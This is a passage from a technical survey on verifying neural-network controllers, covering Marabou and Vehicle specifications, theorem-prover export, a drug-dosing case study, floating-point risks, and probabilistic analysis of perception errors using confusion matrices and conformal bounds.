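Suppose Marabou returns the inputs z₀ = 0.5 and z₁ = 0.25 for the car, with an output of −0.5. The value of c + 16z₀ − 8z₁ is then 5.5, which exceeds the limit of 5.25. In metres, the readings are 0 and −2, so the car has moved 2 m to the right in the last second. The ideal output is −2. With an output of −0.5 and no further disturbance, the car would be 1.5 m right of the centre at the next step. Sensor error and a gust could add another 1.75 m and take it off the road.

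When a tool reports a counterexample, the team should first run its input through the network as deployed. In VNN-COMP, some tools reported counterexamples with outputs that differed from those a standard ONNX program computed for the same inputs. A tiny violation may be a rounding artefact.

If the violation is real, the team also has to decide whether the input can occur. If the input is outside the invariant or corresponds to no physical state, P is too wide. The readings here are possible under the car's invariant, so three responses remain.

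To retrain the network, the team adds this input and others near it to the training data, with target outputs close to −2. It then has to rerun the whole network proof.

Sometimes an engineer can repair a network by changing a few weights directly. Suppose that, after retraining has removed the worst case, further queries show that c + 16z₀ − 8z₁ always lies between 3.0 and 5.4. Lowering the output layer's bias by 0.2 shifts the range to between 2.8 and 5.2, which is within the limits. This works for the car because the condition simply adds the output to the other terms. Changes deeper in the network have less predictable effects.

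**Revising ψ.** If the sensor's error never exceeds 0.1 m, the car's safety can be proved with a looser bound, 1.7 instead of 1.25. In the network's units, the input range becomes 0.1125 to 0.8875 and the limits become 2.3 and 5.7, so a value of 5.5 is now acceptable. The team has to redo the system proof with the new bound and confirm that the sensor is that accurate.

### Joining the proofs on paper

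When the network proof succeeds, someone has to connect it to the system proof. People usually write the specification separately for the training software, the verifier and the theorem prover, then judge by eye that all three versions agree. In the 2026 study, Daggitt and colleagues, including Teuber, criticize Teuber and colleagues' proofs for cruise control and aircraft for also relying on a connection made outside any tool.

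The order of the inputs is easy to get wrong. Suppose the verifier's query treats the first input as the current reading, but the car's software sends the previous reading first. Both proofs are still valid, but if the wind rises once by 1 m/s and then stays constant, the car is 1 m from the centre at step 1, 3 m at step 2 and 6 m at step 3, even with a network that computes the ideal formula perfectly.

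Values can also diverge over time. If a team retrains its network and forgets to rerun the verifier, the theorem prover still accepts the old assumption. If the team changes the sensor's error bound in the system proof, the verifier's query still contains the old number. Neither tool reports the mismatch, because neither has access to the other's files.

### One specification, three translations

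Daggitt and colleagues designed the Vehicle language to remove these separate copies. A user declares the network and its number of inputs and outputs, writes the scaling as a short function, and states the property in physical units. The user can declare numbers that vary between systems, such as a patient's weight, as parameters and supply their values later. The compiler then produces three things.

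The compiler uses a method called differentiable logic to turn the property into a training loss, a formula that measures how badly the network violates the property. In one simple version, the loss for the car is the amount by which |c + 2x₀ − x₁| exceeds 1.25. If the readings are 1 and 0 m and the network outputs 0, the expression equals 2 and the loss is 0.75. Ordinary training software can reduce this loss along with the usual one. This does not guarantee that the trained network satisfies the property.

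**Solver queries.** The compiler substitutes the scaling into the property, eliminates the physical variables and writes queries for Marabou. For the car, it produces the two queries given earlier. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back to metres. If the property is nonlinear or alternates between "every" and "some", the compiler rejects it and reports which part caused the error.

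**Theorem-prover code.** The compiler writes a file that declares the network as an unknown function and assumes the verified property. The person building the system proof imports this file. Vehicle also caches the verifier's results with a hash of the network file, a short code that changes if the file changes. Whenever Agda rechecks the proof, it calls Vehicle to compare the hashes. If the network has been retrained, the recheck fails immediately, without rerunning Marabou.

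CAISAR is the other main specification language. It builds on WhyML, an established language for program verification, and handles properties that involve more than one network. It can send one specification to all the leading network verifiers or make several of them work together. Vehicle reaches far fewer tools, but it addresses the embedding gap and supports training and export to theorem provers, none of which CAISAR does. This comparison comes largely from Cordeiro and colleagues, who include developers of both systems. A team that only wants to verify a network has good reason to choose CAISAR, but one that also has a system proof needs Vehicle's additional features.

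### Exporting to four theorem provers

The 2026 Vehicle study extends the export from Agda to Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and proves in all four that the crosswind car stays safe for unbounded time. The table gives the lines of code involved. Theorem provers need a library for tensors, the arrays of numbers that networks use, and only Isabelle already had one.

| | Agda | Rocq | Isabelle/HOL | Imandra |
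|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor library | 192 | 939 | 783 (already existed) | 1,055 |
| Other supporting code | 204 | 219 | 178 | 684 |
| Code added to the Vehicle compiler | 772 | 720 | 981 | 862 |
| Checks the stored network hash | yes | yes | no | no |

Adding a prover takes little work compared with writing the 60,000 lines of Haskell that connect Vehicle to training software and solvers, so it makes sense to choose the prover whose mathematical libraries suit the plant. Agda has no standard library of real numbers, so Vehicle replaces them with fractions. Fractions are enough for the car but not for a plant described by exponentials. Rocq has extensive libraries for calculus.

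The Isabelle export states the network's property as an explicit assumption of the theorems that use it, rather than as an axiom available to every proof in the file. This makes the dependence on the verifier easier to see. But Isabelle and Imandra do not check the hash, so a team that uses them needs its own procedure for detecting when the network has been retrained.

### A drug-dosing controller

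The study's main example is a device that gives a patient repeated doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic. Its network calculates the next dose from the drug's current concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The requirement is that the concentration never exceed a safe limit, C_safe.

After a single dose D, the model gives the concentration at time t as

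C(D, t) = D·ka / (Vd·(ka − ke)) · (e^(−ke·t) − e^(−ka·t)),

where Vd is the volume of blood, ka is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug and ke is the rate at which it eliminates it. The concentration rises, peaks at

t* = ln(ka/ke) / (ka − ke)

and then falls. For ka = 3.5 and ke = 4.5, the peak comes at t* = ln(0.778)/(−1), or about 0.25. The two exponentials are then about 0.323 and 0.415, so the peak concentration is

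3.5/(−1) × (0.323 − 0.415) × D/Vd ≈ 0.32 × D/Vd.

Daggitt and colleagues require the interval between doses to be at least t*. By the time the device gives a new dose, every earlier dose has then passed its peak, and the drug that remains can only decrease. The total after the new dose can therefore never exceed the current concentration plus the new dose's own peak. This gives the specification:

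for every permitted input, current concentration + C(network's dose, t*) ≤ C_safe.

For example, let C_safe be 30, the volume 10 and the current concentration 20. The new dose may add at most 10 at its peak, so the network may give at most about 310 units. With no drug in the blood, it may give up to about 930 units.

The system proof is an induction on the number of doses. If the concentration has stayed within the limit so far, the specification ensures that it stays there until the next dose, and therefore indefinitely. The exponentials make the plant nonlinear, but for a given patient they are constants in the specification. The condition on the network is therefore linear, and Marabou can check it.

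The peak time and its exponentials are usually irrational, so the query uses decimal approximations, rounded to overestimate the peak. The Rocq library CoqInterval proves that the approximations err in that direction.

The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long. To show that a network can meet the specification, the researchers used Vehicle to train one with five inputs, hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLUs, and one output, then verified it with Marabou. They believe theirs is the first proof in a general-purpose theorem prover that a neural controller keeps a continuous plant safe for unbounded time.

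The model greatly simplifies the patient. It treats the body as one container of blood and adds up only the doses the network has given, so drug from earlier treatment affects the first dose but not the modelled total. The specification also allows underdosing, so a network could satisfy it while giving almost no drug and leaving the infection untreated.

A mismatch in the published files shows why reviewers should check even an automated join. The command printed in the paper sets ka to 3.5 and ke to 4.5, but the exported Rocq file has the two values swapped. The two versions probably come from different runs, since Vehicle takes the exported values from its cache. The difference would matter if someone had copied the values by hand. With the exported values, the peak concentration is 0.41 × D/Vd, so a dose of 930, which is just safe under the printed values, would raise this patient's concentration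 to almost 39.

The other detail concerns strict inequalities, where Marabou's limitations led the researchers to adapt the specification. The exported version requires a dose above zero at every concentration, and below 0.001 once the concentration is within 1% of the limit. At exactly 30, however, the original specification permits no dose. The excess would be less than 0.0001, which is medically unimportant, but the exported conditions alone don't imply the inequality that the system proof uses. Software that treated any output below 0.001 as zero would close this gap, and a reviewer should look for such a step.

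### What must still be trusted

Even a machine-checked system proof assumes the network's property, which the theorem prover has not checked. Besides the plant model, the user still has to trust the parts of the chain listed in the table.

| Part | Example of a fault | Protection available now |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle compiler | The exported file has x + 4/8 instead of (x + 4)/8 | Machine-checked proofs for the loss and the queries, but not for the export |
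| Solver | A bug or a rounding error makes it report "proved" | Certificates from Marabou |
| Arithmetic | The deployed network rounds differently from the model the solver checked | A margin in the specification |
| Deployed code | The robot runs another version of the network or the scaling | A hash of the ONNX file |

A compiler fault of the kind in the first row could result in a theorem-prover proof that is valid but about a different controller. Daggitt and colleagues justify the translation of logical conditions into theorem-prover code with a written argument, which assumes that several parts of the compiler are correct. They consider the remaining risk low because the Vehicle language is small.

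The arithmetic is a more serious concern. Most verifiers model arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round results to a limited number of digits, so the order of operations can affect the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice leaves it unchanged, but adding the two 1s together first and then adding their sum gives 16,777,218. ONNX does not fix the order of operations, and parallel hardware may change it from one run to the next.

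Cordeiro and colleagues describe research in which such differences invalidated a proof. Jia and Rinard found inputs that violate verified properties once the network runs in floating point. Zombori and colleagues built networks with hidden backdoors that verifiers miss if they ignore rounding. Both results come from deliberate searches or constructions, so a small, ordinary controller is probably at much less risk, but this doesn't justify assuming that the error is zero.

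For the crosswind car, a team can verify the network against a bound of 1.24 m instead of 1.25 m, which leaves 1 cm for rounding error. The team must still show that the error stays below 1 cm. That should be easy for a small network in 32-bit arithmetic, but many robots use 8-bit integers to save power. With 256 levels between −4 and 4 m, each sensor reading can be off by 1.6 cm. Sensor errors count three times in the car's proof, so they use up 4.7 cm. Rounding an output that ranges from −9.75 to 9.75 adds another 3.8 cm, bringing the total to 8.5 cm of the available 1.25 m, before any allowance for rounded weights. Special verifiers for integer networks can check the rounded version directly.

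The ONNX file is usually also a copy, which engineers convert from the training software and may convert again for a dedicated chip. The hash shows that the ONNX file hasn't changed since verification, but not what the chip runs or whether the robot scales its readings correctly. Engineers can run the same few thousand inputs through the ONNX file and the finished robot software and compare the outputs. This test can reveal a wrong scaling or a swapped input, but it doesn't prove that the outputs always match.

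### Proof certificates

A certificate lets someone confirm a solver's result without trusting the solver. If the solver finds a violation, the counterexample is enough, because anyone can run it through the network, but a claim that no counterexample exists needs a proof that can be checked.

In the small network from the first section, whose output is the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1, the solver had to show that the output y cannot exceed 1. In the case x₁ ≥ x₂, the constraints were y = x₁, x₁ ≤ 1 and y > 1. Combining them gives 1 < 1, which is impossible. For every case the solver examined, a certificate records which constraints to combine and what to multiply each by. The checker only has to do the arithmetic and confirm that the cases cover all possibilities, so it can be much simpler than a solver and easier to verify.

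Marabou can produce these certificates for ReLUs and several similar functions. Its built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can make rounding errors too. Researchers have written another checker in Imandra that uses exact arithmetic, but it is slower. A certificate has to cover every case, so it may be very large for a difficult query.

Vehicle doesn't yet pass certificates on to theorem provers, although Daggitt and colleagues plan to add this. To make full use of the certificates, the prover would also need a description of the actual network. The networks verified entirely inside theorem provers so far have had at most a few hundred neurons. The drug-dosing network, with 192 ReLUs, is within that range, but most perception networks are far larger.

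A longer-term aim is proof-carrying code, in which a supplier delivers software with a proof, or certificate, that the customer can confirm using its own small checker. A robot manufacturer could then accept a retrained network from a supplier without repeating the verification or trusting the supplier's tools. For networks, this is still mostly a proposal. A certificate would remove the need to trust the solver, but the manufacturer would still have to establish that the certified specification is the one its system proof needs and that the robot's arithmetic matches the certificate's.

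## Linking component error rates to system probabilities

Many perception networks cannot be proved correct because they are wrong on some inputs. For example, TaxiNet, a network that guides an aircraft along a taxiway, is wrong in 30% of its test images about whether the aircraft is pointing left, right or straight ahead. A team using such a network has to weaken the requirement. Instead of proving that the aircraft never leaves the taxiway, the team calculates the probability that it leaves within a given number of steps.

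### Rates per image and risks per run

Suppose that the error in the warehouse robot's distance estimate exceeds its 0.5 m bound in one image out of 10,000. If these failures are independent, the probability of at least one in 1,000 images is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The robot takes ten images a second, so the probability of at least one failure is about 9.5% in 100 seconds of driving and about 97% in an hour.

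Showing that an error rate is low also takes a lot of testing. A network with error rate p passes all n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If a network passes all n tests, the team can therefore say with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most about 3/n. Supporting a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 images without a miss. Keeping the risk of a miss to 1% per hour requires a rate of 1 in 3.6 million, which takes 10.8 million images to support.

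### Errors that come in clusters

Errors on consecutive images are not independent. Two images taken a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene, so glare that causes an error in one will probably cause an error in the next. The table shows how much this dependence can matter over 1,000 images with an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Event | Probability if misses are independent | Highest probability under any dependence |
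|---|---|---|
| At least one miss | 9.5% | 10% |
| Three misses in a row | about 1 in a billion | 3.3% |

The last column follows from two facts. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), which here is 1,000 × 0.0001 = 10%. The average number of misses per run is 0.1, so at most one run in 30 can contain three or more.

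Assuming independence therefore makes little difference to the estimated risk of a single miss. But many robots tolerate an isolated miss and fail only after several in a row, and for these robots the assumption can make the risk of failure look millions of times smaller than it is.

Dependence also weakens test results. Suppose the 30,000 test images come from 30 drives, and the lighting determines whether a whole drive goes well or badly. The team then has only 30 independent tests, which support an error rate of about 10% rather than 0.01%. Counting runs is safer. If the robot completes 300 separate one-hour runs without a miss, on different days and at different sites, the team can claim a risk of at most 1% per hour, however the errors cluster within a run. Those runs contain the same 10.8 million images as before, so the stronger argument requires no extra driving.

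### From a confusion matrix to a Markov model

A component can miss its error bound without causing an accident, so to find the probability of an accident, the team has to model what the controller and the plant do after each error. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for TaxiNet, for which the same group also derived a worst-case assumption.

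Their starting point is the confusion matrix, a table that developers routinely use to count how often a network gives each answer for each true state. The matrix for heading gives these percentages:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (7,035 images) | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left (2,101 images) | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right (1,972 images) | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

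A second matrix covers the distance from the centre line, which the researchers divided into five intervals. The two matrices replace the camera and the network in a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Every control step has three parts:

1. The model draws an estimated distance and heading at random, using the rows for the true state.
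2. The controller chooses a steering command from the estimate.
3. The aircraft moves to the next state, which is an error state if it breaks the 8 m limit on distance or the 35-degree limit on heading.

The size of the model depends on the number of possible estimates, not the size of the network. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, then adds up the probabilities of all paths that lead to an error. For the taxiway, the query is P=? [F (cte = −1)], the probability that the distance from the line (cte) eventually reaches its error value, −1. PRISM computes this in under 0.1 seconds for a run of 30 steps.

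The aircraft can exceed the heading limit in two steps. It starts on the line, pointing straight. With probability 26.6%, the estimate makes the controller turn right, mostly because the network misclassifies a straight heading as left. The aircraft is then right of the line and pointing right. With probability 3.7%, the next estimate makes it turn right again, which exceeds the limit. The probability of this path is therefore about 0.98%, and the other two-step path adds almost nothing.

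### The effect of a run-time guard

Păsăreanu and colleagues also modelled a guard that rejects suspicious images. It uses rules, extracted by an earlier method of theirs, that describe neuron values in the last layers before the output. These values tend to occur when the estimate is wrong by more than 1 m or 5 degrees. If an image matches a rule, the system discards it and takes another. After ten rejections in a row, it aborts, for example by handing control to the pilot. Of the 11,108 images, 82.1% pass the guard.

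The paper plots its system-level results without tabulating them. The last three rows below come from a calculation with the published probabilities.

| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Correct distance interval | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Correct heading interval | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Heading limit broken within two steps | 0.98% | 0.43% |
| Off the taxiway within three steps | 0.91% | 0.40% |
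| Average number of steps before either violation | 46 | 87 |

The guard roughly halves the risk, although it improves accuracy by only a few percentage points. An aircraft that breaks a safety limit after 87 steps on average is still far too unsafe to use. This simple model has only three steering commands, so a real aircraft with a smoother controller might do much better.

Păsăreanu and colleagues conclude that aborts are very rare. If images are independent, the probability of ten rejections in a row is 0.179¹⁰, about 3 in 100 million. But the system takes the ten images one after another from nearly the same position. If they were practically identical, all ten would be rejected whenever the first was, which is 17.9% of the time. The true probability must lie between these two figures. It can't be calculated from a confusion matrix, so the team would have to measure how often rejections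 follow each other in recorded drives.

If an aircraft is pointing right because glare misled the network, the sun is probably still in view, so the network's next estimate is less accurate than the average for that heading. An engineer can allow for this by adding lighting to the state and using a separate confusion matrix for each lighting condition, but each matrix needs its own test images.

An error recorded as zero in the matrix may still occur. None of the 2,101 images of an aircraft pointing left produced the estimate "right", but the rule above allows a rate of up to 0.14%. To account for limited data, the researchers used FACT, a tool that turns the counts into a confidence interval for the system's probability. In two hours, FACT got no further than a horizon setting of 4, which allows three control steps. The analysis also left out every transition that did not occur in the data,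 so the intervals may be too optimistic.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

Accuracy weights all errors equally, even though some affect system risk more than others. In the TaxiNet model, suppose retraining corrects the network's estimates for 105 test images, which raises accuracy by slightly under one percentage point. If the aircraft points right in these images and the network had estimated left, the risk of breaking the heading limit within two steps falls from 0.98% to 0.49%. If the network had instead estimated straight, the risk stays at 0.98%.

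Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, propose judging a classifier by the probability that the whole system meets its requirements. In their example, a car drives along a road divided into 65 cells. The car must stop in cell 56 if a pedestrian is on the sidewalk beside cell 57, and must not stop there otherwise. At each step the classifier reports "pedestrian", "object" or "empty", and the car slows down for the first two and speeds up for the third. When a pedestrian is present, the probabilities of these reports are 10/15, 2/15 and 3/15, respectively.

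At an initial speed of ten cells per step, the car has to slow down at every step to stop in time. It therefore needs nine reports in a row that are either "pedestrian" or "object", and then one that is "pedestrian":

(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.089.

The paper prints this result as 0.895, which is ten times too high. With the correct value, a network that recognises two-thirds of pedestrians stops the car correctly in only 9% of encounters. Here the assumption of independence may understate the system's performance. If the network gave each pedestrian the same label in every image, the car would stop correctly in 67% of encounters.

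Developers often tune a network for recall, the share of real pedestrians it detects, at the expense of precision, the share of its "pedestrian" reports that are correct. When Badithela and colleagues varied both, high recall with low precision made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian but also more likely to stop unnecessarily. High precision with low recall had the opposite effect, so maximising either one could not satisfy both requirements. Speed also mattered, because a slow car takes more images before the crossing and has more chances to recover from a misclassification. The best balance between precision and recall therefore depends on the controller as well as the network. The researchers studied only stationary surroundings and left moving pedestrians to future work.

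### Intervals instead of single probabilities

A confusion matrix from a limited number of images gives only estimates of the error rates. If the network makes a certain error in 10 of 200 images, the best estimate of the rate is 5%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.4% to 9%. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) keeps the whole interval in the model, which becomes an interval Markov decision process. The model checker may then use the least favourable probability within each interval, and the least favourable next state when the continuous motion could lead from one cell of the state space to several others.

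The guarantee then has two levels. The intervals contain the true error rates with a stated confidence. If they do, the probability of a safe run is at least the calculated value.

In the first experiment, a simulated agent has to reach a target within 100 steps without hitting either of two walls. It knows its own position but receives noisy estimates of the target's. The researchers divided the area into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. Model checking gave a lower bound of 69% on the probability of success from the corner farthest from the target. In 1,000 simulated runs under the same conditions, the agent succeeded every time.

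Much of that gap comes from the tiles. Each tile merges many positions, and the model checker assumes the worst of them. In a test of different tile sizes, the guaranteed probability rose from 3.6% with tiles 1 unit wide to 69.5% at 0.75 and 99.98% at 0.5. The main experiment also used 0.5-unit tiles, but its result was much lower, and the paper does not explain why. A low guarantee from this kind of model may therefore reflect a coarse model more than a bad network.

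The 95% confidence is also weaker than the paper suggests, because it applies to each tile separately. The published algorithm divides the permitted 5% failure probability among the intervals within a tile, but not among the 576 tiles. Achieving 95% confidence for the whole model would require wider intervals, which would lower the guaranteed probability.

The second experiment, mountain car, is a standard benchmark in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from noisy images. The model checker guaranteed that the car reaches the top with 99.91% probability, but the two published starting states are only a few steps from the top, with the car already moving fast. Peper and colleagues acknowledge that the method scales poorly, especially for nonlinear systems.

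### Conformal error bounds

Another way to use test data is to turn it into an error bound for the system proof. Conformal prediction does this without any assumption about the shape of the error distribution. The team runs the network on n images that it did not use for training, sorts the errors by size, and takes as the bound the error at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and α is the permitted probability of exceeding the bound. With 99 images and α = 5%, the bound is the 95th smallest error. If the next image comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It is therefore within the bound with a probability of at least 95%.

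This has to be applied to whole runs rather than single images, because a perception contract must hold for every estimate in a run. The simulated aircraft landings in an earlier section broke their contracts about 14 times each. Each run is therefore treated as one data point, represented by its largest error. With 99 recorded landings, the probability is at least 95% that every error in a new landing stays within the 95th smallest of the 99 maximum errors. Errors may cluster within a landing, as long as the landings are independent of each other. If a system proof shows that the aircraft is safe whenever all estimates are inside this bound, the aircraft lands safely with a probability of at least 95%. A 99.9% guarantee would need at least 999 recorded landings.

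A bound on the largest error in a run is often wide because one difficult region determines it. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) therefore calculates a separate bound for each region of the state space. On mountain car, these bounds gave significantly smaller reachable sets than time-dependent conformal bounds did.

Using separate error bounds for short and long range can let the warehouse robot brake later. Suppose a single conformal bound is 0.6 m only because the estimates are poor at long range, while errors within 3 m of the pallet stay below 0.2 m. With the single bound, the robot has to brake when the estimate reaches 2.5 m. With separate bounds, it can wait until 2.1 m. If each bound holds throughout a run with 99% probability, both hold with at least 98% probability, by the union bound.

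Large regions still mix easy and difficult states, but smaller ones each contain fewer test runs, and there are more failure probabilities to add up. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) uses a genetic algorithm to search for the division that gives the tightest bounds. In two case studies, this method was less conservative than the previous best. As with the contract for the landing aircraft, the final bounds should come from fresh data.

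The coverage of a conformal bound is an average over all runs, so a 95% bound can still be valid if 5% of runs take place in fog and the network fails in every one of them. The recorded runs also depend on the controller. If a team replaces it, the robot may visit different states, so the team has to record new runs.

### Combining tests with proofs

Real systems often have some components that a team can prove correct and others that it can only test. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, combine the two kinds of evidence. Engineers describe the environment in Scenic, a programming language for random scenarios, such as a highway with varying weather and traffic. They then write an assume-guarantee contract for each component and support it in one of three ways:

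- **Testing.** The tool simulates random scenarios, counts how many satisfy the contract, and calculates a lower limit on the probability that the contract holds, at a chosen confidence.
- **Proof.** The engineer proves the contract in the interactive theorem prover Lean, which gives a probability of 1.
- **Assumption.** The engineer states a probability and a confidence, for instance from a manufacturer's data sheet.

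To combine two contracts that hold with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the tool uses the union bound. Both hold together with a probability of at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1.

Adding the components' failure probabilities gives an upper bound on the system's failure probability, even if the same rainy day makes both components fail. Contracts at 99% and 95.59% therefore give a guarantee of 94.59%, only slightly below the 94.63% obtained by multiplying the probabilities. With 100 components at 99% each, however, the guarantee would fall to zero. The confidence levels for the two contracts are multiplied, which requires the evidence for each to be independent.

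The first case study is an emergency-braking system that must stay more than 5 m behind the car in front. It takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The manufacturers are assumed to guarantee the radar for cars at least 1.8 m wide and the laser for dry weather. When both conditions are met, two of the three readings are accurate to within 0.1 m, so the median is too, regardless of the camera reading. A Lean proof covers these cases, which make up 35% of the scenarios, so the tool has to simulate only the other 65%. The second case study is a drone with two position sensors that flies along a wall in wind.

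| | Emergency braking | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios covered by proof | 35% | 53% |
| Guarantee from testing all scenarios | 91.55% | 99.61% |
| Guarantee from proof and testing | 94.59% | 99.81% |
| Confidence | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Simulation time for each | 8 hours | 8 hours |

The drone's improvement came from counting scenarios covered by the proof as passes without simulating them. Without the proof, the drone passed all 1,752 simulations. At 99.9% confidence, zero failures in n tests put an upper limit of about 7/n on the failure rate, here 0.39%. With the proof, the tool ran 1,738 simulations and again found no failures. It also drew about 1,980 scenarios that the proof covered, which brought the total to 3,718 passes and halved the limit to 0.19%.

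The braking guarantee is low mainly because the perception contract is strict. A run fails the contract if the distance estimate is ever wrong by more than 0.1 m, even though most such errors would probably not bring the car too close. A looser contract might give a better guarantee, if the system proof still succeeds with it.

The researchers wrote the Lean proofs for the braking system by hand, which took significant time, while an AI coding tool wrote the proofs for the drone in a few minutes. The risk of using AI here is limited because ScenicProver generates the statements to be proved and Lean checks every step.

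Neither case study contains a trained network. The braking example models the camera's output as the true distance plus random noise, and the drone example uses a similar formula for the visual position sensor. The tool accepts black-box components, so a real network could replace these formulas, but the simulator would then have to produce realistic images. Vin and colleagues state that their guarantees apply to the simulated system and leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

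### Dependence on the test distribution

All the probabilities in this section apply only to images or scenarios like those tested. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that their test images are a representative sample from a fixed distribution. A new airport, a wet winter or a dirty lens can make this assumption false, and the calculation does not detect such changes.

A robot's risk of failure can differ severalfold between test and deployment, even when the robot and its network stay the same. Suppose a robot fails in 0.1% of runs in normal light and in 5% of runs with glare. If 2% of the test runs have glare, the measured risk is about 0.2%. At a site where 20% of runs have glare, the risk is about 1.1%, more than five times as high.

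Reporting the error rate for each condition separately is part of the remedy. Customers who know how often glare occurs at a particular site can then calculate the risk there; otherwise, they can use the highest error rate. Testing rare conditions more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards, a form of stratified sampling, also helps. Neither step accounts for conditions that the testers did not identify.

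Pasareanu's 2023 slides, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, reply to the objection that the data may be unrepresentative. She argues that the probabilistic analysis describes the average case, and that a system should be safe at least in the average case. This is a good reason to do the analysis, but it justifies acting on a bad result more than trusting a good one. An aircraft that breaks a limit after 46 steps on ordinary images needs a better network or controller, however it performs in fog. A rate of one violation in a million steps on the same images would be little evidence of how the aircraft performs in fog.

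Pasareanu proposes using out-of-distribution detectors as run-time guards against unfamiliar images. These guards turn some unknown errors into safe stops, but a detector has its own error rate, which developers can measure only on the kinds of unusual images they have collected. She also suggests a parametric analysis, in which the error rates are left unknown and developers use the closed-loop model to determine which values are acceptable. That result does not depend on any test set, but developers still have to show that their network's error rates are acceptable wherever the robot operates.

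Peper and colleagues test the assumption. Before using the robot in a new environment, they record runs there and work out, for each tile, which error rates are plausible given the new data. Their confidence that the old model still applies is the share of these plausible rates that lies within the old intervals. This confidence was between 65% and 78% for four new data sets from the unchanged environment, and zero for ten environments in which the target estimates had a large constant error.

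The test was easy because in all ten environments the agent's success rate had already fallen to about 50% or less. The researchers excluded smaller shifts, which a team would be most likely to overlook, because they could not classify them conclusively. The reported confidence is also the median over all tiles, so it can be high even if the old model is wrong in nearly half of them. The formal guarantee applies to the lowest value over all tiles, which the researchers found too sensitive to tiles with little data. A team could instead check the tiles that contribute most to the calculated risk, which Peper and colleagues suggest for future work.

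If the check fails, the team measures new intervals in the new environment and runs the model checker again. The parts of the model that describe the controller and the plant stay the same.

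## Checking that the link between requirement and component holds

A reviewer of a finished argument usually receives a system requirement, a system proof, a network proof and a list of assumptions with some evidence for each. Even if both proofs are correct, the robot can be unsafe if the connection between the proofs, or between the proofs and the robot, is wrong. A reviewer can find signs of most such faults without redoing either proof.

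### Proofs about no inputs

If no input satisfies P, then "for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))" is vacuously true of every network. Engineers can write such a statement by accident. Suppose the crosswind car's software scales its readings with z = (4 − x)/8, so that positions further left give larger numbers. An engineer who translates −3.25 ≤ x ≤ 3.25 one end at a time gets 0.90625 ≤ z ≤ 0.09375. No number lies in that range, so the verifier finds no counterexample and reports success.

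The usual signs that the input set P is empty are that the proof finishes almost instantly and that an untrained network passes too. To check, the reviewer deletes the output condition and runs the query again. The verifier should return an input straight away. If it reports that none exists, P is empty.

It is harder to notice that P contains only inputs the robot never produces. Suppose the warehouse robot's braking network was verified for distance estimates from 0 to 2.4, meant as metres, but the perception software sends centimetres. The network then receives 240 when the pallet is 2.4 m away, and the proof covers only the last 2.4 cm before the pallet. The reviewer should ask for a log of the network's inputs from test drives and count how many lie in P.

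A system proof can also be vacuous if its assumptions contradict each other. If one engineer assumes a deceleration of at least 2 m/s² and another, thinking of wet floors, assumes at most 1.5 m/s², a theorem prover can derive anything from the two assumptions, including that the robot is safe at any speed. Engineers can rule this out by finding one complete run, with numbers, that satisfies every assumption at once.

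### Assumptions without an owner

Every assumption in the system proof needs either a component that guarantees it or evidence that it holds. The team can check this by listing the assumptions and writing the responsible component or test beside each one. For the warehouse robot, the assumption "at least 5 m from the pallet when autonomous mode begins" has neither, because an operator can select that mode anywhere. The team could add an interlock that refuses autonomous mode unless the estimated distance is at least 5.5 m, which allows for the 0.5 m sensor error.

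An assumption can also appear to have an owner because two teams use the same word for different quantities. Suppose the perception team measures distance from the camera lens, while the requirement concerns distance from the front bumper, which is 0.3 m further forward. Both contracts use the word "distance" and their formulas match, but the bumper may stop 0.2 m from the pallet instead of 0.5 m. For each variable that crosses an interface, the reviewer should compare the units, reference point and time of measurement on both sides.

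### Plant models and delays

The plant model predicts a set of possible next states for each state and command. To test it, engineers replay recorded runs and look for steps in which the real robot ended up outside that set. One such step refutes the model, unless measurement error could explain it.

The recordings should include the worst permitted conditions. The warehouse proof allows 1 m for braking from 2 m/s. If a fully loaded robot takes 1.25 m to stop, its deceleration is 1.6 m/s² and the braking threshold has to rise from 2.4 to 2.65 m.

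Delays are easy to leave out because they appear in neither the network nor the equations of motion. In the crosswind car's model, the network's output changes the velocity before the car next moves. Suppose that on the real car each output takes effect one step late. Suppose also that the wind rises once by 1 m/s and then stays constant, the sensor is perfect, and the network always gives the ideal output.

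| Step | Position without the delay | Position with the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 m right | 1 m right |
| 2 | centre | 2 m right |
| 3 | centre | 1 m right |
| 4 | centre | 3 m left |
| 5 | centre | 7 m left, off the road |

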